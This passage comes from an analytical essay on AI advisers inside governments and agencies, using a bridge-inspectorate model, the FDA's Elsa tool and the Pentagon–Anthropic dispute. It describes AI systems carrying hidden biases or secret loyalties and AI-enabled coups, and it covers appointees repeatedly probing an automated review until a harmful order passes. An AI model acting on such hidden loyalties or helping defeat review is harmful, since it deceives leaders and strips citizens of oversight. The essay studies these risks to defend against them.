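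Niu's statistical test is thin, with 80 observations from ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. When a country's online public services improved, it became less likely to have any publicly recorded AI failure the following year, but the number of recorded failures, where there were any, didn't clearly change. The main estimate is only marginally significant, and the stronger one uses just six countries. Niu accepts that the data can't show whether a government had fewer failures or disclosed fewer. The data also measure how governments deliver services and include nothing on what leaders read. The modern scandals in the article, such as Australia's automated welfare debts, also involve decisions about citizens.

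The argument is strongest as a description of a plausible path. In the deference model, the minister asks a question and the AI answers it. Niu adds that the AI also influences which questions he asks. If the overnight briefing never mentions the northern bridges, he won't ask anyone how many of them to close, and no comparison of estimates will reveal the omission. Niu suggests that systems list the documents they found but left out, with the reasons, and attach an opposing case to every important draft. Both would help, provided that someone who doesn't depend on the system reads them.

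### What limits an AI adviser's influence

Theodore Roosevelt could use Ira Remsen's board against Harvey Wiley because the public respected its chemists. An AI system might persuade a minister that the ten closed bridges are safe, but it won't persuade the engineers' institute or the motoring club, so his expected loss from their campaign stays at 18 points. AI therefore weakens an agency's influence over a leader's beliefs more than it weakens the political protection the agency gets from its allies. Agencies with no outside allies lose the most, because they have only their expertise to rely on.

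But older rivals were easier to criticise. Outsiders knew who was on Team B and what its members thought, and could object to both. A leader's conversations with an AI system are usually private, and the British public learned of Kyle's only because journalists pressed for their release. A system with a hidden bias could also mislead a leader on every subject he asks about, whereas Team B could mislead him only about Soviet weapons.

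The agency's data are a partial defence. A minister can usually order officials to hand over their files, as DOGE's access to federal personnel records showed, but officials still decide what goes into them. An inspectorate that distrusts the minister's AI could describe cracks vaguely, or flood the database with reports that make every bridge look dangerous. That would give officials the power to filter information that Niu fears software will have, and it would mislead an honest minister as effectively as a captured one.

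Legal authority is a firmer obstacle. If the statute gives the inspectorate the decision, an AI estimate changes nothing until the minister replaces the head or changes the law. His new confidence may encourage him to do both, however. If engineers then expect to be overruled, they have less reason to keep learning, as Gailmard and Patty's model implies, and the inspections the AI relies on get worse. Suppose v rises from 0.5 to 3 as a result. The minister's loss is now 3, and he can no longer get the loss of 1 that the inspectorate once gave him.

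The strongest reply to worries about AI advisers is that agencies are biased too, often in ways leaders can't see. Suppose the inspectorate closes 3 bridges too many and the minister thinks it closes 1 too many. Using an unbiased AI with v = 0.5, he would see a gap of about 3 in the first year, and after four years he could estimate the average gap to within about 0.35. He would be right to take over the decision, which would cut his loss from 9 to 0.5. Such a check would help an elected leader whose officials use their expertise as an excuse.

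The minister might benefit without overruling the inspectorate. If it knows that he can check its figures, it can keep its authority by reducing its lean to 0.7, which reduces his loss from 1 to about 0.5.

A leader who wants an independent check on an inspectorate's memo should ask the AI before showing it the memo. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) compared language models' forecasts of company earnings with and without access to professional analysts' consensus. When the models saw only the companies' filings, 41 percent of their forecasts fell within the range of the analysts' forecasts. When they also saw the consensus, 60 percent did, but the forecasts were further from the earnings the companies later reported. The models didn't consistently beat the analysts in either case.

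The same threat can push an agency in the wrong direction. If the AI has a hidden lean of 3, the inspectorate can keep its authority only by leaning at least 2.3 the same way, and the minister's loss rises to about 5. The inspectorate would need no order to do this, and the agreement between its figures and the AI's would look to the minister like confirmation. He could discover the shared lean only from evidence that neither the AI nor the inspectorate produced, such as load tests on a random sample of bridges by engineers from another country. Anyone who controlled the AI would have a good reason to recommend cutting the budget for those tests.

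## AI inside agencies

An agency that distrusts the minister's AI adviser may still use a similar system for its own work. The Bridge Inspectorate could have AI read its engineers' reports, draft closure orders and answer complaints from haulage firms. This could help an understaffed inspectorate, but it could also leave the staff knowing less and easier for a minister to do without.

### The shared-adviser problem

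Suppose the inspectorate's engineers and the minister's AI each miss one dangerous bridge in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only one dangerous bridge in a hundred. If the engineers start relying on the same AI as the minister, both may miss as many as one in ten, because the second check only repeats the first.

The shared-adviser problem is that when a leader and an agency consult the same AI model, the agency no longer forms its view independently. Caughey and colleagues require an agency's goals to come from a process that could have produced a different answer. They also say that an agency can't have autonomous preferences if it depends totally on outside sources for information. An inspectorate that takes its condition estimates from a commercial AI model is in much the same position as one that takes them from haulage firms.

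In the earlier bridge example, the inspectorate leans towards closing 1 bridge too many, while the minister's AI has a hidden lean towards closing 1.5 too few, and its estimates have a variance of 0.5. Suppose the inspectorate's figure becomes a weighted average of its own judgement and the same AI's estimate, with weight a on the AI. The average gap between the inspectorate's figure and the AI's estimate is then 2.5 × (1 − a), and the minister's loss if he accepts the inspectorate's figure is (1 − 2.5a)² + 0.5a².

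| Weight on the AI | Average gap the minister sees | Inspectorate's true lean | Minister's true loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 1 too many | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | None | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 too few | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 too few | 2.75 |

Some reliance on the AI improves the inspectorate's figure here, but only because the AI and the inspectorate happen to lean in opposite directions. If the AI leaned towards closing 1.5 bridges too many, a weight of 0.4 would raise the inspectorate's lean from 1 to 1.2. In either case, the gap between the two figures shrinks steadily as reliance grows, and that gap is the minister's only sign that something is wrong. He is most confident when the figures agree completely, which is also when his loss is greatest.

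Buying from a different supplier helps only if its models make different mistakes. Peterson (2026) notes in *AI Governance under Political Turnover* that government AI systems often share tools, training data and tests, and that an attack on one company's model sometimes works on another's.

An inspectorate can avoid most of the problem if it uses AI to process its own measurements and keeps sending engineers to the bridges, but this takes money. Caughey and colleagues suggest counting the sources that an agency cites as a sign of its autonomy, but AI makes this a poor measure because a single system may have found and summarised all forty documents cited in a report.

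Sharing a model may also weaken an agency's reputation. The agencies Carpenter studied won deference partly because politicians couldn't get the same ability elsewhere. If the inspectorate's assessments come from software that the minister and the haulage firms also have, the minister can reasonably ask why the inspectorate's answer should count for more than his or the firms'. The engineers' institute also has less reason to campaign for an office that employs few engineers. And if the model makes a widely publicized mistake at another agency, the public may stop trusting the inspectorate too.

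### Fewer experts

US agencies were losing experts before AI could have replaced them. More than 300,000 people left the federal government in 2025, far more than joined. The journal *Science* counted more than 10,000 people with doctorates in science or health among those who left, about 14 percent of all federal employees with such doctorates at the end of 2024. Most of these experts retired or resigned.

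Agencies can adopt AI while they are losing staff, as the FDA did. The health department announced about 3,500 job cuts there in spring 2025, and in June the agency launched Elsa, an AI assistant for all its staff. Elsa can summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and help reviewers with trial protocols. In July CNN reported that employees had found it citing studies that did not exist. The agency replied that using Elsa was voluntary.

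The cuts came before Elsa, so it didn't cause them. But a leader who wants to shrink an agency further can say that software like Elsa will cover the work, and outsiders will find it hard to prove otherwise until the agency approves a bad drug.

AI could also stop officials from learning, even if nobody dismisses them. In the earlier example based on Gailmard and Patty's model, an engineer with a 90 percent chance of keeping her post learned her job because the benefit of 6.5 outweighed the cost of 5. Now suppose AI halves the value of her knowledge. Her influence is worth 1 this year instead of 2, and 3 next year instead of 6, while she still gives up 1 in private pay. The benefit falls to 2.8, and even a guaranteed post would raise it only to 3, still below the cost. She stops learning once AI takes over about a fifth of the value of her knowledge. A guaranteed post would raise that limit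 to a quarter, and past that point no tenure rule would make learning worthwhile for her.

But AI may also make learning easier. If a good AI tutor cut the cost of learning from 5 to 2.5, she would learn after all. So the effect depends on whether an agency uses AI to train its juniors or to do the routine cases they used to learn from.

Agencies may cut back on training before the software is good enough to replace anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern across the economy: firms and workers invest less in skills that they expect machines to take over, which makes the takeover more likely. An agency would mostly lose know-how, the expertise that a minister finds hardest to get from an AI adviser. An official who has never closed a main road overnight can't tell whether the AI's plan for doing so is any good.

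### Who chooses the supplier and its settings

An agency that builds its work around a commercial model becomes dependent on the supplier. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, warn that the supplier may go bankrupt, lose interest in the product or use the agency's dependence to blackmail it. In the United States, the White House and central purchasing offices also strongly influence which models agencies can use. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, arranged for several companies to offer agencies their AI systems for almost nothing, in some cases $1. Cheap access helps an agency with a small budget, but after a year of use the agency may find the system hard to give up.

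The White House also sets conditions for the language models agencies buy. In July 2025 Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requiring agencies to buy only models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order described diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI output. The president's budget office issued detailed guidance in December.

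The order addresses a real problem, since a hidden political slant in a supplier's model can mislead ministers. It also told the budget office to let suppliers show their neutrality by disclosing the instructions and tests behind a model, which would help anyone looking for a slant. But the president's own office decides what counts as neutral, so suppliers who want contracts have a reason to guess its preferences. A captured president could use the same rule to slant every agency's software at once.

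The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tested how much say a supplier has over how its AI is used. Claude had been used on federal contracts since 2024. In talks about adding it to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, the Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses", according to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Anthropic agreed, except for mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous lethal weapons.

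On 27 February 2026, Trump told every federal agency on social media to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was declaring the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the results differed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California, ruling on a law about sabotage by adversaries, found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for the company's public criticism. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports she also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood how the technology works and had given the company no chance to explain. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying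 Claude*, adds that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a law that covers anyone who may "manipulate" how a product works. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks fits this description, whatever the motive. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own work but doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

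An AI supplier's limits could stop some of what a captured leader, one whom someone else controls, might want. A model that refuses mass surveillance wouldn't help a captured president with it, and he couldn't dismiss the model's maker. But voters didn't choose Anthropic, and the Pentagon had a fair point that a private company shouldn't decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. The protection also lasts only until the government switches to a supplier with looser limits. In this case the switch took months, because Claude was built deep into the military's systems. A month after the ban, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* relayed a report that the Pentagon was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran.

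Civilian agencies had even less say. Press reports said the FDA's Elsa ran on Claude when it launched, so an order to every agency to stop using Anthropic's products would cover such a tool, whatever the FDA's reviewers thought of it. Unlike an agency that had built up its own staff, one that had replaced them with the software would then have to stop work or learn a new system.

Who can edit the standing instructions for an agency's AI matters as much as who supplies it. These instructions determine, for example, how much weight the AI gives an old crack. If the minister's office can edit them, it can change every assessment in the country in an afternoon, but if only the chief engineer can, the minister has to persuade or replace her first.

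### When a leader no longer needs officials to cooperate

Human officials can refuse, delay or talk to a newspaper, so a leader who wants to do something harmful needs many of them to cooperate. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this need. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone with access to the systems during development could also give them a secret loyalty. This second route resembles the case of the captured leader, except that the captor would control the officials directly and wouldn't need the leader.

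Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone is plotting. They argue that states serve people's interests partly because they need people to pay taxes, fill the army and run the offices. Officials apply the law with some judgement, and soldiers may refuse to fire. Governments have ordinary reasons to replace these people with AI, including cost, competition with other states, and control, since AI systems that work as intended don't build their own power bases or refuse orders out of conscience. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil money and can ignore their citizens.

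In the earlier lorry-weighing scheme, a minister who needed six groups of staff, each with a 50 percent chance of cooperating, had a less than 2 percent chance of starting the scheme. If AI systems that always comply do the work of four groups, his chance rises to 25 percent, and if they do the work of all six, he is certain to start it. Automation would therefore remove much of the protection that comes from schemes being harder to start than to stop.

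Replacing staff with AI would also reduce the chance that anyone outside the agency hears about a harmful order. If each of 400 engineers has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking the order, the chance that at least one does is about 98 percent. If ten engineers supervise software that does the rest of the work, the chance falls to about 10 percent.

Schmitz and Bryson are more optimistic about AI in government, but they share this worry. They draw on Bernardo Zacka's argument that an office is more stable when its staff have different moral outlooks, because some will question an instruction that others accept. Copies of the same program lack this variety. The threat of prison also gives an official a reason to hesitate before obeying an illegal order, but it can't deter software.

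This loss may be smaller than it sounds. Weber thought human officials would work for almost anyone who controlled the top, and the staff of USAID could do little to stop its closure. AI systems can also have limits of their own, as Claude did, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to build systems that refuse to help with a coup. These limits would apply in every office at once, which makes them more reliable than one engineer's conscience, but a single change to the model or the contract could remove them everywhere.

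The forecast also depends on AI spreading much further through government than it has so far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, agencies might automate letters and summaries but still need people for the decisions that a captured leader cares about. Continued progress could let a government remove most of the staff who might object, through a series of budget decisions that each looked sensible.

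### How later governments could exploit automated procedures

Peterson's paper explains how automation could help a bad leader even when honest officials designed it. Courts and auditors want reasons and consistent treatment, so agencies can't act directly on an AI's uncertain judgement and instead build a fixed procedure around it. Actions that score well enough pass review, and the system flags the rest for delay or revision. Peterson calls the boundary between passing and flagged actions the "alignment surface". The procedure also makes abuse easier to spot, because it leaves records and treats similar cases alike.

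A later government inherits the procedure, and its appointees can find the limits by submitting an order, seeing whether the system flags it, rewording it and trying again. If each attempt has a chance h of producing a harmful order that passes and stays in force, the chance of getting at least one in M attempts is 1 − (1 − h)^M. Suppose h is 1 percent. With human reviewers, the appointees might manage five attempts before somebody talked, so their chance would be about 5 percent. If they could make 300 attempts on a machine without anyone reporting them, it would be 95 percent.

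Peterson then simplifies this for a whole government. The chance that harmful but formally lawful orders succeed becomes

1 − exp(−(μ₀ + ηxs))

where x is how much official work runs through the procedure, s is how standardised it is, μ₀ is the risk that would exist anyway, and η gets smaller as safeguards improve. With invented values of μ₀ = 0.1 and η = 2, raising both x and s from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the chance from about 16 to 75 percent. The two tend to rise together. An agency that puts more cases through the system has less time to check doubtful ones by hand, so it writes tighter rules for them.

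Stricter procedures help at first because they expose blatant violations. Once those are rare, further rules expose few more and mainly make it easier to learn where the limits lie, so the total risk can rise. Peterson therefore distinguishes records that let outsiders check a decision, which always reduce risk in his model, from standardised criteria that let insiders reuse a workaround. He suggests limiting how many versions of an order officials can test and keeping the people who run the review apart from those who carry out the policy. Faster appeals would also reduce the harm a bad order does before it is reversed.

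He also expects the danger to remain after its cause has gone. For example, a budget crisis might push a government to automate quickly. After the crisis, a well-meaning successor removes some of the standardised procedure but finds the rest too expensive to rebuild, and the next government inherits what is left.

Peterson's model is formal and uses no data, and its conclusions depend on feedback from the review being stable enough to learn from. He accepts that clearer rules may also shrink the grey area in which a harmful order can pass as lawful, which could cancel the effect. He expects the danger to be smaller where AI only advises. The bad successor in the model is an autocrat, but an elected minister with a lawful programme that officials dislike would benefit from the same predictable procedure, and most voters would probably welcome that.

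### The case for AI in agencies

An agency needs capacity to be autonomous, and AI could add capacity when funding falls short. For example, Congress can slow the FDA's drug reviews by not funding enough reviewers, but the shortage would do less damage if AI did the missing reviewers' paperwork. A small inspectorate with good software might also be able to check the output of a minister's AI, whereas it once had to trust figures from the minister's adviser.

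Schmitz and Bryson see AI as the next step in a long process of digitalisation that has mostly made government easier to inspect. They argue that AI need not blur responsibility, and that when nobody answers for an automated decision, the fault lies in choices the agency made when it designed the system. They say agencies should use AI only if people remain clearly accountable, staff can verify that the system is working correctly, and its use damages neither the agency's legitimacy nor its ability to keep government stable in the long run.

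Good records could make interference harder to hide, provided people outside the minister's office can read them. A minister can now ring the chief engineer and leave no trace. If he had to change the standing instructions of the inspectorate's AI so that it ignored old cracks, a log would show who made the change and when. Auditors could then rerun last year's cases under both versions to count the bridges the change reopened. They can't make such a clean comparison with human officials. But Schmitz and Bryson warn that digital systems don't necessarily create such records or protect them from alteration.

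*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends removing needless bureaucratic obstacles to using advanced AI in government, to help prepare for very fast technological change. An agency that moved much more slowly than the companies it regulates would lose influence in any case.

Agencies and ministers already use the same spreadsheets and legal databases, and nobody thinks this makes an agency less independent. AI that only tidies text or searches files is probably similar. AI that recommends decisions, such as which bridges to close, is different because spreadsheets and databases don't do that.

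### Evidence that would settle the question

Both sides rely mostly on arguments and models, but an agency could test some of the disagreement by giving the same past cases to engineers working alone, engineers using its AI, and the AI used by the minister's office. If the engineers who used AI made fewer mistakes, and different ones from the minister's system, the shared-adviser problem would be small. If their mistakes matched that system's, the agency would have given up its independent view even if its average accuracy had improved. Repeating the test every year with newly hired engineers working alone would show whether they were still learning.

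The order to drop Claude offers a natural experiment, because some offices had built their work around it and others hadn't. If the offices that relied on it produced sharply different output or decisions after switching models, the supplier had been shaping their work more than staff realised. If little changed, AI had been working as ordinary infrastructure.

Changes of government offer another test. Peterson expects agencies that rely heavily on automated review to let through a larger share of contested actions after a new leader arrives. Researchers could compare these agencies with similar ones that still rely on people. A faster change of course wouldn't by itself show harm, because an elected leader is entitled to prompt obedience. Researchers would learn more from how many harmful orders officials or auditors caught, how long each order stayed in force, and whether the system's own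 records helped expose it.
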